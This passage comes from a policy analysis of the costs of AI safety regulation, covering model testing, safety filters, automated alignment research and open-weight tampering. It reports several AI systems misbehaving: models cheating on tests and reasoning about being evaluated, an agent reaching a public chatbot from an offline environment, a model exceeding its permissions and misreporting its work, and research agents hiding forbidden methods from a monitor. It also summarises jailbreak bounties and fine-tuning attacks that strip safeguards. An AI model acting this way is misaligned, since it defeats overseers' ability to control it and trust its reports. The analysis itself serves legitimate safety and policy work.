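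Only four people (5.2%) in the AI group and five (6.6%) in the internet group finished the three core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have lowered people's chances somewhat or more than doubled them.

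The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. A clearer answer would require more participants or more time.

Participants attended an average of 37 sessions each, for a total of more than 22,000 paid hours. Assuming they earned $20 an hour, their pay would be about $450,000, not including the cost of the laboratory, materials and staff.

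The time probably matters more to a developer. The laboratory sessions alone took about twice the 20 business days that the Code suggests, and the results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a new model before the sessions ended. A law that required a trial like this before each release would delay every model by months, and software could not shorten the time that the participants' cells take to grow.

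Neither SB 1047 nor the Code requires trials with people. The Code lists them as one possible method among several, and developers mostly rely on written tests. Models that outperformed experts on biology questions barely helped novices in the laboratory, which is a reason to doubt those tests. If the tests are wrong in this way, a developer would overestimate the danger and perhaps restrict a model unnecessarily. But the participants used models from mid-2025, and newer models or more practised users might do much better.

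### Falling prices and harder tests

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given AI test score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year among the models that offered the best value. It combined model prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with results from three public tests, which covered science questions, competition mathematics and software faults. The estimate for software is very uncertain, because it rests on only 13 data points and its 90% interval includes the possibility that the price did not fall.

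Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Newer models are often larger and generate much more text while they reason. Averaged over all models, the cost of running a test stayed flat or rose. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both trends can occur together. If generating a given amount of text becomes 10 times cheaper, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much text, the best score costs 10 times as much as before.

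A developer testing a new model benefits only partly from the falling price of a given level of AI ability. It has to run the new model, whatever that costs, and can't substitute a cheaper one that gets the same score. It does save money on writing test tasks and grading answers, because models with last year's abilities are now cheap enough to use for that work.

Gundlach and colleagues compared the cost of the *same* tests over time, but more capable models also need harder tests, which cost more. *More compute, more capability*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured this for cybersecurity and software. It found that the number of tokens (words or parts of words) an agent has to process grows roughly in proportion to how long the task would take a skilled person. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task,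 and billions on a week's work.

If tokens cost $1 per million, one attempt that uses a billion tokens would cost $1,000. Eight such attempts at each of 50 tasks would cost $400,000.

A developer that saves money by stopping its tests early could also wrongly conclude that a model is safe, because a model can fail a task only for lack of tokens. AISI set its agents a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated the length of cybersecurity tasks that the best models could reliably complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The estimate was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million.

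AISI previously found that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete doubled every 4.7 months, or grew nearly sixfold each year. If token use grows as AISI's data suggest, a test at the limit of a model's ability would need about 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens each year. AISI's newer results suggest that this limit is rising even faster when models get larger budgets.

The EvalEval Coalition reports that shortened question-and-answer tests can use 100 to 200 times less computing and still rank models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, the best reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5, because each task is a long sequence of actions. For tests in which the agent has to train a model, there is no general method for reducing the computing. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes using software to predict from the early part of an agent's run whether the agent will succeed. This could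 save a lot of computing on ordinary tests, but it is riskier for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a rare success late in a long run may be what the tester needs to see.

In 2025 and 2026, harder tests and more demanding models outweighed the falling price of each unit of testing, at least for developers of the most capable models. In the terms of the earlier worked example, *f* × *k* (the change in the price of each unit times the change in the number of units) seems to have been at least 1 for these models. The evidence comes mostly from public tests of general ability, because developers rarely publish what they spend on testing for weapons or cyberattacks. For a model well behind the frontier, testing has probably become cheaper overall, since existing tests are hard enough for it and cost less to run each year.

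These costs are still small for a frontier developer. In his talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier suggested that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. That is well below the $25 million that Alexander allowed for a developer's testing. Even if the computing cost rose tenfold, it would be minor for a company that spends billions on training. The cost matters much more to universities and nonprofits, including outsiders who might want to use SB 1047's records to replicate a developer's tests.

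### When the result is unclear

A developer may run an expensive test and still not know whether its model is dangerous. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tested it on a set of software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent program. In one case it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

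METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated the cheating:

- If cheating counts as failure, the time horizon is about 11 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the runs with cheating, it is about 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours.

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. After it discarded attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. Running the same tasks again wouldn't solve this, so METR would need more long tasks, with better protection against cheating, and probably people to attempt them for comparison.

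METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert judgement that a cheaper test wouldn't have replaced. Under SB 1047, a developer in this position would have had to defend such a judgement as reasonable care.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this can make a model behave better. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment during its evaluation. The Code requires developers to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately doing badly. Testers therefore have to build more realistic environments and examine the model's reasoning, which makes an evaluation more expensive. If that reasoning stops being informative,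 they may need to study the model's internal workings instead.

METR thinks that tests before release cannot resolve some of these problems. A future model that appears to misbehave less may have improved or may have learned to avoid detection, and METR believes that finding out which requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. For METR's first assessment of risks across several AI companies, one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the company's monitoring of its own agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that assessing a whole company periodically is more promising for these risks than assessing each model at release. SB 1047 and the Code also require reviews after release, but both make release the main occasion for testing. If METR is right, cheaper release tests would address only part of the problem, and the rest would depend on how much access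 developers give to outsiders.

### The exemption for similarly safe models

The Code lets developers skip some of the more expensive duties for a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already shown to be safe. A cheap test that shows this can therefore reduce the cost of complying.

The older model must qualify as a "safe reference model". It must have been on the market before the Code came out or have gone through the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The developer must also know the model's design and abilities well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

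The new model then has to meet three conditions for each risk. The developer must not foresee a materially different way for it to cause harm. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must not know of any difference in design, tools or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. When the evidence is uncertain, the developer has to leave a safety margin.

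If a model qualifies, its developer doesn't have to use outside evaluators before release or give outsiders free access to it afterwards. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer is also excused from the six-monthly updates and from publishing a summary of its report. The developer still has to assess the model itself, although it can reuse any earlier work that still applies. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or do everything it skipped.

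Better low-cost tests would make this exemption easier to use. *PACE* (2026) uses a model's answers to simpler questions to predict its scores on four expensive tests of agents, at less than 1% of the cost. Its predictions are off by less than 4 percentage points on average, and it picks the better of two models about 85% of the time.

PACE gets about one pair of models in seven wrong, and the mistakes are probably most common between models of similar ability. That isn't accurate enough to decide whether a model qualifies for the exemption, which depends on this kind of comparison. The tests PACE predicts also measure general skills, such as coding, and not the ability to make weapons. A developer could use a method like this to find models that are clearly weaker than the reference model, and run the full tests on the others.

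The exemption is most useful for smaller, cheaper versions of existing models and for minor updates. It does little for a developer's most capable new model, because that model usually scores higher than anything the developer has released before. Such a model still needs the full tests, outside evaluators and weeks of work, and delaying its release costs the developer most.

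## Safeguards and the duty to keep risk reasonable

When tests show that a model is dangerous, its developer can add safeguards or withhold the model. Safeguards use computing power and block some harmless requests, but withholding the model means giving up the revenue from it. SB 1047 would have required developers to do one or the other, and the EU rules already do. With better safeguards, developers would have to withhold models less often.

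### What each law requires

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care over safeguards, and would have separately banned them from releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer that had done everything it reasonably could would still have had to hold the model back if the remaining risk was too high. The ban also covered most in-house use, so the developer could not have used the model to write its own software.

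The California Legislature did not define "unreasonable". As with testing, courts would have compared a developer's protocol with those of its competitors, but they would also have considered how faithfully the developer followed its own. The bill called all such considerations "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer couldn't have known in advance that a particular filter was good enough.

SB 1047 also required reasonable care to ensure that people could reliably attribute a model's actions, and any critical harm they caused, to that model. This matters most for agents, which can act on other people's computers. If an agent damages a hospital's network, investigators need to know which model did it. While a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can keep logs, which mainly require storage and engineering time. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's monitoring system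 raised an alert 15 minutes after an agent in training reached a public chatbot from a supposedly offline environment, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

Attribution is much harder when someone other than the developer runs the model. But SB 1047 required it only "to the extent reasonably possible", so developers would not have had to pay for methods that don't exist. Better attribution methods would probably have made this duty more expensive, because developers would have had to use them.

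The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice requires a developer that finds its model's risks unacceptable to add safeguards or security measures and then assess the risks again. A developer with a weak safeguard therefore has to improve it and repeat at least part of the assessment. The developer must also describe in advance which safeguards it would need at each level of risk, and estimate when its models will reach the next level. This gives it time to develop a safeguard before the lack of one delays a release.

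The Code's preamble counts efficiency as part of the state of the art, which developers normally have to match. If a developer can show that a cheaper method is at least as safe, the method merits "consideration for wider adoption". The preamble also encourages targeted safeguards, such as ones that reduce biological risks without unduly restricting useful biomedical work. A European developer can therefore switch to a cheaper filter, and its competitors may then have to explain to the AI Office why they haven't switched too.

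SB 53 and the final RAISE Act contain no general duty of care over safeguards, no release bar and no duty of attribution. But if a large developer commits in its framework not to release a model above a certain level of risk, that commitment works much like a release bar until the developer changes it.

### When a developer owes a precaution

American courts often judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Under the Hand formula, someone who fails to take a precaution is negligent if

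B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution makes the harm less likely but doesn't eliminate it, P is the reduction in probability. Courts rarely do the multiplication, and SB 1047 didn't mention the formula, but it shows how the cost of a safeguard affects the duty to use it.

Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on computing to run a model for its customers, and there is a 3% chance each year that somebody uses the model to cause $500 million of damage. A filter that reduced that chance to 1% would prevent an expected loss of 2% × $500 million = $10 million a year. If the filter adds 24% to the computing bill, it costs $24 million a year, which is more than the loss it prevents, so the developer has no duty to use it. The developer would have a duty to use a new filter that worked equally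 well and added only 1%, or $1 million a year.

The table shows how the same fall in price affects developers whose models pose different levels of risk.

| Expected harm the filter prevents each year | Is a $24 million filter owed? | Is a $1 million filter owed? | Change in the developer's yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | No | No | None |
| $10 million | No | Yes | Rises by $1 million |
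| $50 million | Yes | Yes | Falls by $23 million |

A cheaper safeguard saves money for developers who already had to use one, but others must buy one for the first time. If the possible loss is $500 million, the duty requires the expensive filter only if it reduces the yearly chance of harm by more than 4.8 percentage points, while the threshold for the cheap filter is 0.2 points. The developer in the middle row pays $1 million more than before, but the public avoids an expected $10 million of harm.

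SB 1047 also addressed much larger losses. If a pandemic would cost $1 trillion, a filter that reduced its yearly probability by only 0.01 percentage points would be worth $100 million a year. The duty would then require even the expensive filter, and a developer would keep the whole saving if a cheaper one became available. For the gravest harms, cheaper safeguards would therefore mostly reduce the cost of meeting the duty.

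But nobody knows P. If the filter in the example reduced the yearly chance of harm by 0.02 percentage points instead of 2, it would prevent an expected loss of only $100,000, and the developer wouldn't have a duty to use even the $1 million version. Cheaper filters don't settle disagreements about P, so developers would still have had to pay lawyers and experts to argue about it.

### Why copying competitors isn't enough

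Using the same safeguards as the rest of the industry does not necessarily protect a developer from liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost barges full of coal in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. They had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed weather warnings that would have led them to seek shelter. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable, writing that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

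SB 1047 took a similar approach. It would have required developers to consider industry best practices and guidance from standards bodies, but a developer whose protocol matched those of other developers could still have lost in court. If one company had shown that a good filter cost very little, the attorney general could have used this against any company without one.

Anyone could buy a radio, though, while a developer may not be able to copy a competitor's filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first filters but leaves out some details to protect the system. A court might reasonably excuse a smaller developer that couldn't reproduce the method, at least for a while.

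### How much cheaper filters have become

The best public evidence that safeguards are getting cheaper comes from Anthropic's filters, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each filter uses classifiers, language models that score how harmful a conversation is. Anthropic writes a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden topics in ordinary language, and another model uses it to generate training examples for the classifiers. If the score gets too high while the guarded model is answering, the filter stops the answer.

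The first version of the filter was very hard to beat but too strict to use. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to almost all the dangerous questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. None of them reported a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the filter refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

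Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version using smaller models and many more examples of harmless topics. It added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the guarded model and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. It blocked more than 95% of a prepared set of attacks, compared with 14% for the guarded model alone.

These results covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers used the same methods for all four kinds of weapon, the filter wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. They also tested the practical version only with automated attacks, which are easier to withstand than weeks of attacks by people paid for success. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak against this first generation of filters.

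A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a much cheaper design, which they reached in three steps:

- They replaced the classifier that read only the user's question with one that reads the question and answer together. This made the filter more robust but 50% more expensive.
- They had a small classifier read every conversation and pass only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a larger one.
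- They replaced the small classifier with a "linear probe", a simple calculation on numbers that the guarded model has already produced while writing its answer. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

The probe takes very little computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' example of a medium-sized open model, it uses about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

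The table shows the results at each stage. An attack counts as a high-risk weakness if it got substantial answers to more than five of the test questions.

| Filter | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk weaknesses found | Attempts by human attackers | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
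| Small classifier first | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large, and the evidence for it is convincing. If the older design added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, a new filter that costs 3.5% as much would add about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1%. A developer with a $100 million computing bill would therefore have paid close to the $24 million and $1 million in the earlier example for the older and newer filters.

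The evidence for greater robustness is weaker, because the tests found so few weaknesses. If the final filter were as robust as the version before it, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 weaknesses on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be almost even. If it were no better than the older design, that chance would be about 12%. Attackers, rewards and test questions also differed between the stages. The new filter is probably at least as strong as the older design, but these tests can't confirm the nearly fourfold improvement that the raw rates suggest.

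No attacker found a universal jailbreak against the final filter in about 1,700 hours. But experts outside the bounty programme found some against the previous version, using automated tools and considerable effort. A court deciding whether the remaining risk was reasonable would have to consider attackers like these, who may have more time than bounty participants.

The newer filter refuses about a third less often than the older design. Its refusal rate is 0.05%, compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own implementation of the older design. Anthropic describes the reduction as 87%, but that compares the new rate with an earlier figure of 0.38%, which came from a filter with different rules and different traffic. The refusal rates also include harmful requests that the filter was right to block. One refusal in 2,000 conversations is a small burden for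 most customers, though it probably falls mainly on chemists and biologists.

### Automating the work on a model's behaviour

A filter like this protects against people who ask a model for help with a weapon. SB 1047 also covered critical harm from models that act with little human oversight, and preventing that harm requires changing how the model itself behaves. Researchers normally develop these changes through slow cycles of training and testing.

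Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents do this work. They chose ten ways in which a model can fail to do what people intend:

- telling users what they want to hear
- saying something it knows to be false
- answering confidently when it doesn't know
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- complying with harmful requests that someone has disguised
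- obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes
- seeking power
- exploiting flaws in how people measure its success
- treating people differently because of their demographic group
- revealing private information

For each failure, four agents reviewed the research literature, and then five others, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five repeatedly proposed a training method, described it in a short paper and submitted its code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent used the method to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public tests. Agents could not use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the program rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

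According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the small models' original scores and a perfect score, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved the result on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven failures, no human idea improved the model while leaving its other skills intact. But the researchers had only one attempt, while the agents could learn from about 150. Choosing the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the agents look better than they are. On deception, the average human idea closed only 20% of the gap and the agents closed 85%, but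 Anthropic says the agents' best method was only 20% ahead of the best human one.

Even so, each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips used for training, while eight hours of a human researcher's work on a single idea would cost $1,200.

In a more realistic trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best attempt scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, and the released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. The agent was working to improve its score on this same audit, so the result is little evidence of how the model behaves in areas the audit doesn't cover.

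The method works only for failures that somebody already knows how to measure. Improvements based on a single test did not carry over to others, so developers need several good tests for each failure. Chen and colleagues point out that some dangerous failures may have no test because they are new or very rare. Others may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, which would make each experiment much slower. The version on Anthropic's blog is called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better.

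The researchers caught the agents cheating on 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. A few agents tried to hide a forbidden method from the monitor. None of the final results came from cheating, but a developer that had to show reasonable care would still need to check the work, which would use up some of the money it had saved on researchers.

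### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a commercially valuable model that it couldn't make safe enough in time. It had planned to release the model in October as an improved version of its most capable model for ChatGPT and for Codex, its coding product.

In internal tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued projects without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

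The failures were partly a side effect of an improvement. OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult, and according to Mint, it had to choose between a more persistent model and one that reliably stayed within its authority. Progress on this problem can also be lost. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but GPT-6.1 fell short on this, among other things.

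OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). That was between two and a half and seven weeks later than an October launch. OpenAI hasn't published the cost of the delay. If the new model would have brought in an extra $100 million a week, the company lost or postponed between about $240 million and $670 million of revenue. Some customers would have waited and paid later, and OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. But even a much smaller loss would exceed the $23 million a year that the cheaper filter saved in the earlier example.

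No release bar required OpenAI to do this. SB 53 has none, and the company applied its own standard. SB 1047 might not have required it either, because a model can exceed its instructions and misreport its work without posing an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or a comparable disaster. A release bar adds to a developer's costs only when the developer would otherwise release the model, perhaps because a competitor is about to release one.

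Developers don't always keep to voluntary standards under that kind of pressure. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of models that became too powerful for it to control, but dropped the commitment in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI slowed the release of the original GPT-6 Astra in August because the model could carry out cyberattacks, and Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to such a step for that reason. Under SB 1047, a developer in a similar position could not have gone back on its commitment if a court was likely to find the risk unreasonable.

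A better technique would have helped OpenAI a great deal in October. If automated researchers needed only 60 hours to fix a model's tendency to exceed its authority, a delay of several weeks might shrink to a few days. But Chen and colleagues expect slow progress on this kind of failure, since it often shows up only in long tasks. OpenAI also had plenty of money and skilled staff, so it needed a method that worked, and making the same methods cheaper would not have helped it much.

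### How much of the cost depends on technique

If safeguards were perfect and free, a developer would never have to hold back a model or block a harmless request. It would still have to document what it had done and keep logs, but these cost little compared with a delayed release. Almost all of the cost of this duty under SB 1047 and the EU rules therefore depends on the quality of safety techniques. This is less true of testing, because even a perfect test can reveal a reason to delay.

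Existing techniques have so far reduced the smaller part of that cost. Filtering out questions about weapons took almost a quarter of a model's computing bill in early 2025 and about 1% a year later. The larger part is the revenue developers lose when a model isn't safe enough to release, and that loss increasingly depends on how agents behave during long tasks. Automated alignment research may reduce the loss, but the evidence comes mostly from small models and from failures that are easy to measure.

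The law would remain uncertain even after any realistic improvement in safeguards. As long as filters sometimes fail, a developer and an attorney general can disagree about whether the remaining risk is reasonable, and a developer that fears losing the argument may delay a release that a court would have allowed. Regulators could reduce such delays by approving particular safeguards in advance, as O'Keefe and Frazier suggest for compliance tools.

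## Open-weight models and changes made by others

A filter protects a model only while the developer runs the model. Meta, OpenAI and other companies have released open-weight models, which anyone can download, run without the filter, and fine-tune until they stop refusing requests. SB 1047 would have made the original developer responsible for many of these altered copies, at a time when nobody knew how to build safeguards that would survive these changes.

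### Who would have been responsible for a copy

SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care over safeguards and barred unreasonably risky releases. Both duties applied to any "covered model derivative" as well as to the developer's own model, while several others, such as incident reporting, applied only to derivatives "controlled by the developer". A developer that published its weights was therefore responsible for copies it could neither monitor nor change.

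Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies modified without fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. Whether a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative depended on how much computing the fine-tuning took and what it cost. The table shows the rules in the final text.

| Computing used for fine-tuning | Cost of $10 million or less | Cost above $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 × 10^25 operations | Neither a derivative nor a covered model | Derivative: the original developer is responsible |
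| More than 3 × 10^25 operations | Neither a derivative nor a covered model | New covered model: whoever fine-tuned it is responsible |

An unmodified copy is a derivative, so the original developer is responsible for its safeguards. The person who downloads it has no duties under the bill, though criminal law still applies to them.

SB 1047's definition of a derivative includes a fine-tuned copy of a covered model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the bill makes nobody responsible for a copy that someone fine-tunes for $1 million. That was almost certainly a drafting mistake. The definition also includes copies whose safeguards someone has removed without any fine-tuning, and it makes little sense to cover those and the expensive fine-tunes but not the cheaper ones. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy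 or modified version of a covered model. It adds that a person who fine-tunes a model for less than $10 million "has no obligations under the bill", so the sponsors evidently meant the original developer to be responsible.

A court might well have reached that result anyway, because the developer also had to stop its *original* model from materially enabling a critical harm, and a model that somebody can turn into a weapons adviser for $1 million arguably does enable one. But the developer would have had a respectable argument to the contrary that covered most fine-tuning, since few people spend more than $10 million on it.

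A company that spends $20 million on fine-tuning a model takes over responsibility for the new copy only if it also uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations. At the price implied by the bill's main thresholds, $100 million for 10^26 operations, $20 million buys only 2 × 10^25. The copy would then be a derivative, and the original developer would still be responsible for it. Computing would have to be a third cheaper for responsibility to pass to the company that did the fine-tuning.

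### Why safeguards don't survive a download

People can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Developers can only make this harder. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands hostile training on thousands of examples, but when other researchers test such defences, the best last only several hundred steps (small adjustments of the weights). Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

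*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of modification. Five were versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist harmful use or tampering. The testers used a scale from 0 to 1 to score how fully and convincingly each model answered harmful requests, and counted only modifications that left the model with at least nine-tenths of its score on a general test. For every model, at least one modification produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. Most of the models were small, and the test measured whether they would comply, not whether they knew anything dangerous. The results still show that open-weight developers can rely very little on refusal training.

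Developers also cannot withdraw a flawed open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers, after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues say people download more than 3 million times a month.

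Reasonable care would not have required developers to use safeguards that didn't exist. The ban on risky releases would have been harder to comply with. If a model was harmless even without safeguards, its developer could have published the weights with little to fear. But no available method could have made copies safe if the model was dangerous without safeguards, so its developer would have had to keep the weights private and give up everything it hoped to gain from an open release.

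To find out which kind of model it had, a developer would have had to attack its own safeguards by fine-tuning, and hardly any did. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight release, gpt-oss, whose developer reported such a test beforehand.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A model that never learned dangerous information is harder to misuse than one trained to withhold it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (learned numbers) from scratch. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

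The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the team's best post-training safeguards could withstand. At 1% of the training cost, a developer would pay $1 million to protect a $100 million model this way.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it in a prompt or lets it look up. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried survived an attack that combined supplying such information with fine-tuning. They point out that a person with a search tool could also find the information without a model. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that was reasonably accessible elsewhere, so this weakness might have mattered less in court than it did in their tests.

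In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a fine-tuning run of ten thousand steps costs only about $50, provided the attacker has the skill and a suitable dataset. Their own experiment used models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made at least the larger models worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, and barely changed performance on other proteins. Restoring the lost abilities cost at most about $80, even for the largest model.

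Two other papers from 2026 improve on simple filtering, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes removing individual words and parts of words from training data instead of whole documents. The largest model filtered this way had 1.8 billion parameters and predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing. A model filtered by removing whole documents did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 30th of the computing.

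In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and also, at intervals during training, adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the documents they had removed. A model with about 1 billion parameters trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, 20 times as many as after filtering alone. It also did slightly worse on biology and general questions.

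That is a large relative gain, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training data. For the three smaller models in the study, the share was between 0.01% and 0.02%. If the same range applied to a model that cost $100 million to train, an attacker could undo the safeguard for $10,000 to $20,000. That might deter a curious amateur but is unlikely to deter an organised group.

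Filtering is a much stronger safeguard than these dollar figures suggest if a shortage of data would hold attackers back. Good instructions for building a weapon are presumably much scarcer than medical articles, which are plentiful. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether this scarcity would stop attackers.

Filtering also suits only some of the harms in SB 1047. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and poorly for general tendencies such as willingness to comply with harmful requests. It may not work for hacking, because defending networks takes much of the same knowledge as attacking them. Even in biology the results are mixed, and one attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss was ineffective. A developer may discover such a failure only after a long training run, and then have to retrain the model from the beginning.

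### The open-source objection and the sponsors' reply

Critics of SB 1047 made two complaints about open models. One concerned the people who modify them. In a letter to Wiener, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way", including start-ups, would be subject to the law. It warned that at least three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. The firm misread this figure, which applied to the computing used to fine-tune a model that was already covered, not to a model's total computing.

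The final text added a $10 million cost condition. The sponsors could therefore reply, correctly, that people who spent less than that on fine-tuning were not developers and had no duties. This largely answered the complaint about start-ups that modify other companies' models. But it did not help the original developer, whom the sponsors expected to be responsible for those cheaper copies.

Companies and groups that release open models made the other complaint. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta told Wiener that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and required them to meet standards that didn't exist. In a joint letter, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) objected to making developers certify outcomes that were "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify", especially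 for derivatives. They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

The three organisations were criticising a version that required "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. The final text required reasonable care instead, so developers no longer had to give assurances about the outcome. This addressed part of their complaint, but the bar on release remained. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom for a veto, it still called the duties "perhaps impossible to comply with" for open-source AI.

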